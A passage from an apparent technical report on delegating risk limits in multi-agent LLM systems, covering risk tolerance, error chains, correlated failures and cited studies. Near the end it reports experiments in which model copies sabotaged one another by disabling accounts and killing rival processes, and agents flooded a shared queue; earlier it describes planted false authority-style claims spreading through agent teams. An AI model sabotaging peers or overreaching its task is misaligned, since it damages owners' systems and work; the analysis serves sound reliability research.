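Independence allows each subagent to use the whole of T, but it makes almost no difference to how the owner's other limit, a 1% chance of a harmful outage per run, must be divided. If n actions can each cause an outage, each one's share of a cap δ is about δ/n. For the four irreversible actions, knowing that they are independent raises the equal share only from 0.25% to 0.251%.

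Correlation between failures has the opposite effect under the outage cap. If all four actions would fail in exactly the same runs, each could carry a full 1% chance of an outage and the system would still meet the cap, because four outages in one run count as a single harmful run. Under the money tolerance, the same correlation would cut each subagent's share to T/4. The two limits differ because the cap doesn't depend on the size of the harm.

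The cap also doesn't account for benefits or attitudes to risk. A bold subagent and a cautious one use the same share of it if each takes an action with a 0.25% chance of causing an outage. A subagent can't get a larger share by showing that its action is very valuable, even though it might be reasonable for an orchestrator to give it one.

An owner who confuses the two limits might divide T by 20 as if it were a cap, which would make independent subagents too cautious. The owner might also give each subagent the whole 1% as if it were T, which would let the system as a whole take too much risk.

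### Which limits belong to which agent

The value of one more change can be split into a part that a subagent can calculate and a part that it can't. If the orchestrator has already admitted k − 1 similar changes, the next one is worth

(μ − σ²/(2T)) − (k − 1)ρσ²/T.

The expression in brackets depends only on the change and the owner's T. The last term is a penalty for overlap with changes already admitted, and only an agent that can see the whole run can calculate it.

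The subagent should judge its own reversible action with the owner's full T, drop it if the result is negative, and otherwise report its estimates of μ and σ to the orchestrator. The orchestrator subtracts the overlap charge and admits the action if the result is still positive. In the example with ρ = 0.3, each change is worth $800 on its own, minus $120 for every similar change already admitted. The seventh still adds $80, but the eighth would cost the owner $40, so the orchestrator stops at seven. If the changes differ, it can admit the best ones first. Where the overlap is clearly negligible, the subagent can go ahead without asking.

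The orchestrator should also set the cap on outages and each subagent's share of it, because the cap depends on how many irreversible actions the run includes. A subagent should estimate the chance that its own action causes an outage and compare that chance with its share.

Under this arrangement, the orchestrator and its subagents use the same T, so neither is more cautious than the other. The orchestrator applies T to the whole run, and a subagent applies it to one action. If an owner suspects that the orchestrator is reckless, making the subagents timid is a poor remedy. They would refuse good changes, and the orchestrator could still approve bad ones. Rabin and Bazerman warn against the same approach in companies, where they expect it to lose money without removing the risk.

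### When the forecasts are wrong

All of this depends on the subagents' estimates of μ, which may be too high. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that people are too cautious about risk, but also too optimistic in their forecasts because they focus on the details of their own plan and neglect how similar plans turned out. In an organisation with both biases, some of the caution may offset the optimism, so removing the caution alone could make matters worse. If language models share this optimism, telling subagents to use the owner's full T could have the same effect.

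Lowering T is a poor remedy, though, because it penalises actions for being variable, even if their forecasts are accurate. Suppose two changes have forecasts that are both $700 too high:

| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast saving | $600 | $2,000 |
| True average saving | −$100 | $1,300 |
| Standard deviation | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Owner's true value, T = $40,000 | −$113 | $850 |
| Subagent's estimate, T = $8,000 | $538 | −$250 |

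The owner would want to accept B and refuse A, but a subagent with the lower tolerance does the opposite. The subagent would do better to keep the owner's T and subtract $700 from both forecasts.

To know what to subtract, someone has to compare past forecasts with results. Thaler recommends such records as the cure for overconfidence, and describes an American football team that had filing cabinets full of its scouts' reports but had never analysed them. The team's leaders all had firm opinions about who their best scout was. Thaler and a former student persuaded the team to have the data entered, then analysed it and found only one good scout, whom none of the leaders had named. A software team can keep such records with little effort because its agents already log what they propose and what happens afterwards.

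Correcting for the average error leaves the errors that vary from run to run, and subagents running on the same model may share those errors. A shared error in μ acts like correlation between the results, even if the changes are otherwise independent. In the example, suppose all 20 forecasts are off by the same unknown amount, with a standard deviation of $2,000. If all 20 changes go ahead, the value of each falls from $800 to −$200. Averaging more forecasts from the same model would not remove this error, so the orchestrator has to include it in its estimate of ρ.

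### When losses are rare and large

The formula measures risk by variance alone, which works for a normal distribution but can fail badly for a rare disaster. An action might save $1,090 in 1,999 cases out of 2,000 and lose about $178,000 in the remaining case. Its mean is $1,000 and its standard deviation is $4,000, as before, so the formula again values it at $800. The exponential utility function itself values it at about −$600, so the owner should refuse the action even though the formula approves it.

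Part of the argument still holds because, with exponential utility, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up whatever their distributions. Each subagent should therefore still use the full T for independent actions, but it must calculate the penalty from the whole distribution instead of the variance. That requires estimating the probability of the worst case, which is the figure the subagent is least likely to know.

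Exponential utility also assumes T stays the same however much the owner has already lost. That is reasonable for small stakes, but a company close to bankruptcy will usually become more cautious. Rabin and Bazerman make an exception to risk neutrality for this situation. For the maintenance system, it makes sense to use T for reversible changes with moderate losses, and to control irreversible actions with the cap on outages and separate limits on permanent harm. A subagent should not exceed those limits, even when the expected saving is high.

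### When a subagent takes risk neutrality as licence

Where stakes are small compared with T, a subagent should be close to risk-neutral, but a model may take "be risk-neutral" in its prompt as permission to be careless. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), a study of decisions made in pairs, found that a simple persona systematically shifted language-model agents' risk taking. It warns that small changes in how a persona is framed could lead, intentionally or not, to excessive risk in high-stakes settings.

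The study did not test subagents with access to live systems, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. It is still a good reason to give a subagent a rule for particular actions instead of describing its character as "bold" or "risk-neutral". In the independent case, that rule could be to make a reversible change if its expected saving, after correction for past errors, is more than $200. A subagent that follows this rule will refuse a change with an expected saving of $100, which a risk-neutral agent would accept.

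Subagents can misread even a precise rule, so the owner needs to check whether they follow it. The orchestrator's log of accepted and refused changes is better evidence than the subagents' own answers, because a subagent using the wrong tolerance will accept changes below the $200 line or refuse changes above it. Asking subagents is not reliable, since agents' judgements in the same study about who was responsible for a decision had little connection to how far they had compromised.

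## How errors build up along a delegation chain

A subagent can apply the right risk limit and still delete the wrong table, because its decision relies on other agents' work. The orchestrator may have described the table badly, or a helper agent may have missed a program that still uses it. Each agent added to the chain can introduce another error of this kind.

### The series formula

Engineers call a system a series system if it works only when every part works. If a result depends on n steps, and each has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that they all go right is

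(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a delegation chain has 20 steps and each is independently right 99% of the time, all 20 go right in about 82% of runs (0.99²⁰). For all 20 to go right in 99% of runs, the error rate per step can be at most about 0.05%.

Checking makes this easier to reach. If a check after each step catches 90% of errors and the agent corrects them, the error rate at each step can be ten times higher, about 0.5%. But checks also raise false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of good work, 20 checks will interrupt about a third of error-free runs.

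Steps can form a series system even if they don't happen one after another. For example, a software release that combines fixes from 20 subagents is a series system if any one bad fix breaks the release.

The formula assumes that the steps fail independently, as does the product of trust scores in the Delegation Risk Framework. Without that assumption, 20 steps that each fail 1% of the time could all succeed in anywhere from 80% to 99% of runs.

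The formula also counts every error as a failure of the whole job, which is too pessimistic in three cases:

- Errors can cancel. If one subagent overestimates the disk space it needs by 10 GB and another underestimates by 10 GB, the total is still right.
- A later step can repair them. Code that doesn't run will fail its tests, and the subagent will fix it.
- Some don't matter, such as a misspelt comment in a program.

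But the estimate can be too optimistic if the owner measures p by testing each subagent with carefully written instructions. In a real run, the orchestrator writes the instructions, and its mistakes add to the subagent's own.

### What gets lost at a handoff

Suppose the owner asks the orchestrator to delete all backups older than 90 days, except those of customers in a legal dispute. The orchestrator shortens this to "delete backups older than 90 days". The subagent follows that instruction exactly and destroys evidence. It had no way to notice the mistake, because the orchestrator left out the exception.

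*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents with private information. It lists "scope distortion" as one way delegation goes wrong, and treats it as a form of disobeying the task specification that gets worse when each agent has its own private context.

Guidance can also be lost without being paraphrased. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a Claude Code session in which Garg activated skills (files of specialised guidance) for the main agent and assumed that its subagents would follow them too. However, a subagent gets a skill only if the orchestrator passes it on. A project's standing instruction file does reach subagents by default, so a rule such as "never drop a table without a backup" is safer there than in a skill.

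As subagents report results back up the chain, their guesses can be mistaken for facts. A subagent that has searched half the code and found no use of a table may report that "the table is unused". The agent above it then receives a confident conclusion and can't tell that half the code went unsearched. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which the later agents in a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

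Reid and colleagues illustrate how one such error can spread with an invented example in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third reorganises the factory, and a fourth books a fleet of trucks. Each does its own job competently. The paper argues that a human colleague might have questioned the number, while a language model typically accepts it as a premise. In another of its examples, a grid-management agent correctly reports that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer about to fail. A communications agent takes this to mean "fixed" and wrongly tells the public that they can use power as normal. The surge in demand causes a second blackout.

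A subagent that cannot see the whole task may also take an action that is safe only when it works alone. One of Garg's four subagents ran a command that temporarily sets aside all unsaved changes in a code repository while the others were still writing to it. Nothing broke, but the subagent had put the others' work at risk. Garg now forbids commands that affect the whole repository while several agents are working in it.

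Some of these losses are easy to prevent. The orchestrator can copy the owner's constraints word for word into every instruction, and a subagent can report what it searched as well as what it concluded.

The best-known attempt to sort such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), their dataset has more than 1,600 annotated logs of runs from seven frameworks, and they found 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a set of just over 200 logs, 42% of failures were specification problems such as ambiguous instructions, 37% were misalignment between agents, and 21% were failures to verify the work. These percentages don't show how often a handoff goes wrong, because they cover only failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has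 the same limitation, because it analyses only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Cemri and colleagues also tested models that are now well out of date, though an exception left out of a handoff would mislead a stronger subagent just as badly.

### How far a planted error spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it. They tested six popular frameworks, with three or four agents in each. The error eventually spread to every agent in five of the frameworks, and to an average of 89% of agents in the sixth, LangChain. Some teams included a reviewer, but that did not reliably stop the error from spreading.

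This measures how far an error travels after one agent has accepted it, not how often agents make errors. The notice was also unusually persuasive because the researchers put it in the agent's system-level instructions, which models are trained to follow. In a separate test, they put a bare false claim in an ordinary message. It reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in every setting except one, where the figure was 47%. When they presented the claim as company policy or as approved by an administrator, it reached the final result in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth.

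A mistake seems to be most dangerous when it looks like an instruction from someone with authority. This is a particular problem for orchestrators, because a subagent has good reason to treat everything in its instructions as authoritative.

Xie and colleagues also varied where the error started in two frameworks with a central orchestrator. An error planted in the orchestrator spread to 100% of the system, while one planted in a subagent spread to 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. They conclude that the orchestrator blocks most errors from subagents, but these numbers may overstate how much it blocks. The teams had four agents, so if the figures are shares of agents, one subagent repeating its own error would already give 25%. In that case, the subagent must have ignored the notice or never had a turn in many runs.

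Their mathematical model treats an error like an infection. In each round, an agent has a probability β of picking up the error from each infected agent whose messages it reads, and a probability δ of dropping an error it already has. Early on, the error spreads if

βλ > δ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whose messages. For an orchestrator and three subagents, λ is about 1.73. In one such system, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.42 and δ at 0.08, so βλ is 0.73, about nine times δ. In a one-way chain, though, λ is zero, because no message ever returns to an earlier agent. The rule then predicts no growth, even if every agent passes the error to the next. An owner should not use it to judge a simple pipeline.

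The same paper tested several kinds of check on three of the frameworks, using the bare and the disguised false claims:

| Check | Final result free of the error | Usable result, free of the error | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| A guard replaces any whole message it judges unsafe | 79% | 11% | 19,900 |
| A filter examines single claims, light version | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
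| The same filter, strictest version | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

Self-review did little against a disguised claim. The guard stopped most of the errors but also most of the work, so it was too cautious. The filter compares each claim with facts it has already confirmed and sends contradictions back to the agent that wrote them. Its ability to block messages was essential. When the strict version could detect errors but not block them, only 3% of final results were free of the error, against 2% with no defence. A check that only adds a warning to a log should therefore not count towards the 90% in the series calculation.

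### Teams with and without a coordinator

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations, and gave every design the same prompts, tools and total computation. In the "independent" teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the "centralised" teams, an orchestrator reviewed the outputs first.

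They report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. It would be natural to read these as failure rates, but they are estimates, taken from the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Single agents failed 53% of the tasks, so no team could have failed 17 times as often. The failure rates in this table follow from the average success rates in the study:

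| Design | Tasks failed | Compared with a single agent | Amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised (agents debate as peers) | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid (orchestrator and peer messages) | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues themselves put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3. Either calculation gives a far smaller effect on results than the headline amplification figures. Those figures also did not help predict success once the analysis included other features of the teams. An owner should not multiply a 1% risk by 17, or assume that adding an orchestrator will cut it to a quarter.

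*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if n agents make independent errors, and any undetected error spoils the result, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. An orchestrator that catches a share d of the errors lowers this limit to n(1 − d). With four subagents, it would have to catch three-quarters of the errors to bring the limit down to a single agent's failure rate. The paper cites Kim and colleagues' figures of 17.2 and 4.4 as supporting evidence, but the largest team they tested had nine agents, so a ratio of this kind could be at most nine, not 17.2.

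Their breakdown of errors gives better evidence that a coordinator helps. Single agents left out a fact they needed in 16% to 25% of cases, while centralised teams did so in 8%. The coordinator introduced other errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, but only in 1.8% of cases. In hybrid teams, where the subagents also wrote to one another, the rate of these errors was 12.4%.

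The averages combine very different results across tasks. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because separate agents could study regulations, company filings and operations at the same time. On a planning task in Minecraft, the teams lowered the rate from 57% to 28%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the object in three turns. The team divided these steps among three agents and used much of its computation for messages.

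In the benchmark closest to the maintenance system, agents try to fix real software faults. Single agents fixed 52% of them, centralised teams 51% and independent teams 44%. With only 20 faults per combination, the difference between 52% and 51% is not meaningful, but there is no sign that splitting the work made it more reliable.

Kim and colleagues held total computation equal, so each agent in a team had less of it than a single agent did. An owner who pays for more computation might get better results from a team. The newest models they tested, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also more than a year old. The finding that held up best in their statistical checks is that teams help less when a single agent already does well, and tend to do harm once it succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Current models pass that mark on many more tasks, which would favour single agents.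 However, *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (2026) reports that better planning and tool use have made some team designs practical that were previously too fragile.

### The case for fewer levels

Anthropic has seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then get equivalent results from a single agent with a better prompt. Its guide compares repeated handoffs to a game of telephone. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The guide recommends dividing work by the information it requires instead of by type of activity, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests. Garg adopted a similar rule after two of his subagents each had to learn the same part of a program. He now prefers two to four subagents at a time, and when a plan calls for five or more, he asks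 whether some tasks belong together.

Some subagents exist only because an older model needed them. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date. *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet* gives an example from Anthropic's work. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a long programming job had to be reset repeatedly, and information could get lost each time the work passed to a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.5 could do the job in one continuous session, and with Opus 4.6 Anthropic also stopped dividing it into short stages.

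*Agent Decomposition* (2026) summarises a 2026 workshop at which Anthropic demonstrated how to fold subagents back into the main agent. The instructor started with an inventory assistant that had a 400-line prompt and several subagents, moved its policies into skills that the main agent loads when it needs them, replaced much of the rest with code, and kept one subagent where isolation was still useful. A skill leaves the work with the agent that already knows the owner's constraints, so that agent doesn't have to restate them to a subagent.

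*The Structure Is The Intelligence* describes an independent attempt to repeat the exercise. The original assistant ran three subagents on every task, needed or not, and failed its evaluation 29% of the time. The rebuilt version used up to 97% fewer tokens. However, its score had already reached 100% after the first change, which only moved the policies out of the long prompt. The experiment supports removing subagents to save money, but gives no clear evidence that removing them reduced errors.

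Owners can also replace the language model orchestrator with fixed program code. Microsoft's *Conductor* (2026) uses such code to route work between agents when the developer knows the job's structure in advance. Code can pass on the exception for customers in a legal dispute exactly as the owner wrote it, every time. But it can't adapt the plan when a job turns out to be unusual, so it suits a routine weekly clean-up better than a search for an unknown fault.

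### When splitting still pays

The strongest results for teams come from broad research. Runkle reports on the blog of the software company LangChain that, in Anthropic's internal tests in 2025, a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Part of that gain may come from extra computation. According to Anthropic figures that Willison quotes, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. Research also suits the design because the subagents search in parallel. If one finds nothing, the others' findings are still good, so the series formula hardly applies.

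Splitting can also keep clutter out of the orchestrator's context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) recommends it for side tasks such as tracing how a login service works. Garg's orchestrator lacked that separation. It checked on its subagents by loading their full transcripts, which added tens of thousands of tokens each time and stayed in its context for the rest of the session. A cluttered context makes an orchestrator more likely to fail to apply a constraint, and the orchestrator's errors reach every subagent.

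A subagent that only checks other agents' work is often worth adding to a delegation chain. It can test a finished program without knowing how it was written, so it needs little background and little can get lost in the handoff. According to Anthropic, its main weakness is declaring success after one or two tests. Its instructions should therefore list every test to run and include some inputs that ought to fail.

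### The error rate each level can have

In the maintenance system, each of the four irreversible actions has a 0.25% share of the owner's limit on outages. The combined errors of all the agents that contribute to an action have to stay within that share.

If an orchestrator deletes a database table itself, an error can enter at one step, its own judgement. If it delegates the deletion to a subagent, an error can enter at two steps, the orchestrator's instruction and the subagent's judgement. If the subagent then asks a helper to search the code for uses of the table, its request and the helper's report bring the total to four. Each further level of helpers adds two more.

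| Who is involved | Steps | Allowed error rate per step, no check | With a check that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator only | 1 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| One subagent | 2 | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| Subagent and helper | 4 | 0.063% | 0.63% |
| Subagent, helper and the helper's helper | 6 | 0.042% | 0.42% |

The table assumes that every uncaught error causes an outage. More generally, the allowed error rate per step is approximately

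p = s / (k × m × h),

where s is the action's share of the limit, k is the number of steps, m is the fraction of errors that the checks miss, and h is the chance that a missed error causes an outage. If only one wrong deletion in five causes an outage, every figure in the table is five times higher. The deleted data is still gone in the other four cases, so a separate limit on permanent loss has to cover them.

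The formula gives the same answer for a check after every step and for a single check just before the deletion, if each check catches 90% of the errors that reach it. For reversible work, earlier checks save effort. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, a correction at the second step came after an average of one round of contaminated work, compared with nearly four for a correction at the sixth. The best time to check a deletion is often just before it runs, because a program can then check the live database for recent use of the table.

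Removing the helper from the chain doubles the error rate allowed at each remaining step, while adding a check that catches 90% of errors multiplies it by ten. The check is this effective only if it uses its own evidence. A checker that accepts the helper's report will approve the deletion for the same wrong reason as the subagent.

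## What changes when subagents make the same mistakes

Subagents can repeat another agent's mistakes by relying on its report. Sharing a model, a tool or an instruction from the orchestrator can also lead many of them to the same wrong action. The correlation between their errors, ρ, can make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on which risk the owner limits and whether the agents are acting or checking.

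### Three effects on risk

Suppose each of the 20 subagents installs one fix, and each fix has a 1% chance of causing a fault that costs $5,000. In the middle column below, half of each subagent's faults come from a single cause that affects all 20, such as a wrong version number in the orchestrator's instructions.

| Per run | Independent failures | Half share one cause | All share one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
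| Chance of at least one fault | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 fixes fail | Practically zero | 0.5% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected shortfall at 1% | $10,500 | $54,800 | $100,000 |

As with the outage cap, correlation lowers the chance of at least one fault, so an owner who caps that chance would rate the last system the safest. Correlation also raises the chance of a very large total loss, so an owner who could not survive losing $100,000 would rate that system the worst. Expected loss is the same in all three cases, so an owner who looked only at expected loss would miss this difference.

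Correlation also weakens redundant checks. Suppose three reviewers examine every proposed deletion, each misses 5% of the dangerous ones, and any one of them can block a deletion. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.0125% of dangerous deletions (0.05³), or one in 8,000. Now suppose a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as not knowing that a billing job reads the table once a year. All three then miss about 1% of dangerous deletions, about 80 times as many.

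Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the general formula. If a shared cause makes all m agents fail with probability π, and otherwise each fails independently with probability a, the chance that they all fail is

π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

In the example, π is 1% and a is about 4%, which gives 1.007%. A fourth reviewer would reduce this to 1.0003%, and adding more could never bring it below 1%.

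### The effective number of agents

A common way to express correlation is the effective number of agents,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

This is the number of independent agents whose average would be as steady as that of N correlated ones. The same denominator reduces each subagent's share of the owner's T. Twenty agents are equivalent to about seven independent agents at a correlation of 0.1, and to three at 0.3. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.3 even a thousand agents are equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones.

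The effective number describes averages, and it can badly understate the chance that every agent fails. The three reviewers with a shared cause have a pairwise correlation of 0.19, so their effective number is about 2.2. Two independent reviewers would both miss a dangerous deletion 0.25% of the time, but all three of these reviewers miss it 1% of the time.

Chen proves that for three or more agents, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail together. If three reviewers each miss 5% of cases and every pair has a correlation of 0.19, the rate at which all three miss the same case could be anywhere from zero to 1.16%. At zero, each pair shares some blind spots, but all three share none. An owner who relies on several checks therefore has to count the cases that all of them miss.

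### How to estimate ρ

Estimating the correlation takes a set of tasks with known answers:

1. Give every agent the same tasks and mark each result right or wrong.
2. For each pair of agents, record their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the share of tasks on which both are wrong, p₁₂.
3. Calculate ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).
4. Average the result over all pairs.

For example, if two reviewers each miss 10 of 100 dangerous deletions, including four that both miss, ρ is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.33.

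Measuring how often agents agree is a poor substitute for testing them on cases with known answers, because agreement depends more on accuracy than on whether the agents share mistakes. Accurate agents agree mostly because they are both right. On yes-or-no questions, two independent checkers that are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of cases, while two equally accurate checkers that always fail together agree on 100%. If two independent checkers are each right only 70% of the time, they agree on 58%.

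To avoid this, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts only the questions that both models get wrong and measures how often their wrong answers match. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who compared teams of agents.) The measure is useful for votes, because different wrong answers split the incorrect votes. It doesn't show how often both models are wrong, which is what matters for a check that can only approve or block.

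The estimate of ρ also depends on the test tasks. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows that for separate runs of one model, ρ measures how much the difficulty of the tasks varies for that model. If the model has a 5% chance of error on every task, its errors are independent and ρ is 0. If it always fails on one task in 20 and never on the rest, its error rate is still 5%, but ρ is 1. So an owner who wants to estimate ρ for database deletions has to test on database deletions.

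Chen warns against using the wrong correlation for ρ in a simulation. A common kind of simulation gives each agent a hidden, normally distributed score on each task and counts a failure when the score falls below a threshold. The correct ρ here is the correlation between the hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between right-or-wrong results. In Chen's mathematics data, the correlation was 0.78 for hidden scores and 0.53 for right-or-wrong results. Using 0.53 predicted that all the models would fail together on 0.16% of problems, while using 0.78 predicted 2.1%. They all failed on 5.2%.

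Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the correct answers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "this table is in use" and "this table is not in use". If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, because one of the claims must be false. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that pairs of models both accepted, depending on the dataset. It can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

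### How often different models fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Choosing randomly among the wrong options would give 13% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not make an owner's checks more independent.

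*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Going from five models to nine raised that number only from 1.96 to 2.18.

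A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72% of the time. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases, so a unanimous panel is weak evidence that a deletion is safe. Ambiguity in the sentences, measured by how much people disagreed about them, explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer breakdown. Panels of people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, though this estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable and uses ten per item instead of nine. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old.

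A newer test gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer. The pool included some weak models, which also lowers a vote's accuracy, but they alone cannot explain the result, because 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

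Manrique and colleagues also report that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If this figure is the share choosing the most popular wrong option, it is less striking, because chance alone can make that share high. It is always 100% when only one model fails, and it averages 67% when two fail and choose at random among three wrong options.

Chen's is the largest study of current models, covering 67 from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It measures how often all the models fail the same task. If they are all wrong on the same 5% of tasks, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can be right on more than 95%.

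| Type of task | Models | Tasks | Every model wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| Science, free response | Not all 67 | 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0% | 0% to about 3% |

The science rows show how much shared failure depends on the form of the test. Chen took 79 multiple-choice questions that the models had never all got wrong, removed the options, and found ten that every model then got wrong. When there are options, at least one model will usually guess correctly. A subagent deciding how to repair a database has no list of options, so an owner who tests agents on multiple-choice questions is likely to underestimate how often they fail together.

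Shared failures are also hard to rule out. The last row has none in 130 tasks, but the true rate could still be 3%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of dangerous deletions get past every reviewer, the owner would need to test the reviewers on about 3,000 known dangerous deletions without a single shared miss.

Shared mistakes can make a system too cautious as well as too permissive. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated companies that each use a language model to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 companies chose applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each company used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, but the result suggests that if one checker wrongly refuses a subagent's harmless request, a second checker may well refuse it too.

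### When copies of a model make the same choice

An orchestrator often starts many subagents on the same model with similar instructions. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments on what such agents do when they have a free choice. In one, 30 agents came online together to build a game, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

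A duplicate branch name is harmless, but the same habit can overload a system. Anthropic also gave agents a job queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly started background programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The queue was a shared trigger, a single event or input that prompts many agents to take the same action at once. Repeating a request is reasonable for one agent that needs its job to run, but when many agents did it at once, it failed for nearly all of them.

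Anthropic told three copies of a model to move one program to three different programming languages, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon made the same mistake of assuming that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began sabotaging one another's work, for example by disabling accounts and repeatedly killing rival processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs eventually ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. An orchestrator can prevent this misunderstanding by telling subagents who else is working on the same files and why.

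Different models can also make the same bet. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed stocks. When all three made a call on the same stock, they all said "buy" 97% of the time in calm markets and 96% after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Much of that correlation follows from the identical calls, since three models that all say "buy" must be right or wrong together. The figures also leave out days when any of the models said "hold". DeepSeek said "sell" in 27% of its calls, so the models probably disagreed more often than these numbers suggest.

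Anthropic expects less uniformity in real deployments, where agents have different backgrounds and run on different models. The maintenance system is closer to the experiments, because its subagents get their instructions from one orchestrator. If the orchestrator recommends clearing old backups whenever disk space runs low, a single low-space warning could lead all 20 subagents to delete backups at once. The owner, who planned for about four irreversible actions per run, would then get 20.

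### Misplaced trust between agents

One agent's mistake can also spread to other agents if they believe it too readily. Anthropic tested this by giving a listener agent 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. The listener couldn't see the routes and relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a careful listener could identify the liar by noticing contradictions. When the rate of lying was higher, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

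A second experiment tested the opposite failure. Anthropic gave four agents different sets of facts about a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four shared supported the wrong choice, while the facts known to only one agent supported the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

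Telling agents to be more sceptical would help with the lying scout but make the second problem worse, because the agent with the decisive fact is also the only one reporting it. Anthropic argues that trust has to depend on both the source and the evidence.

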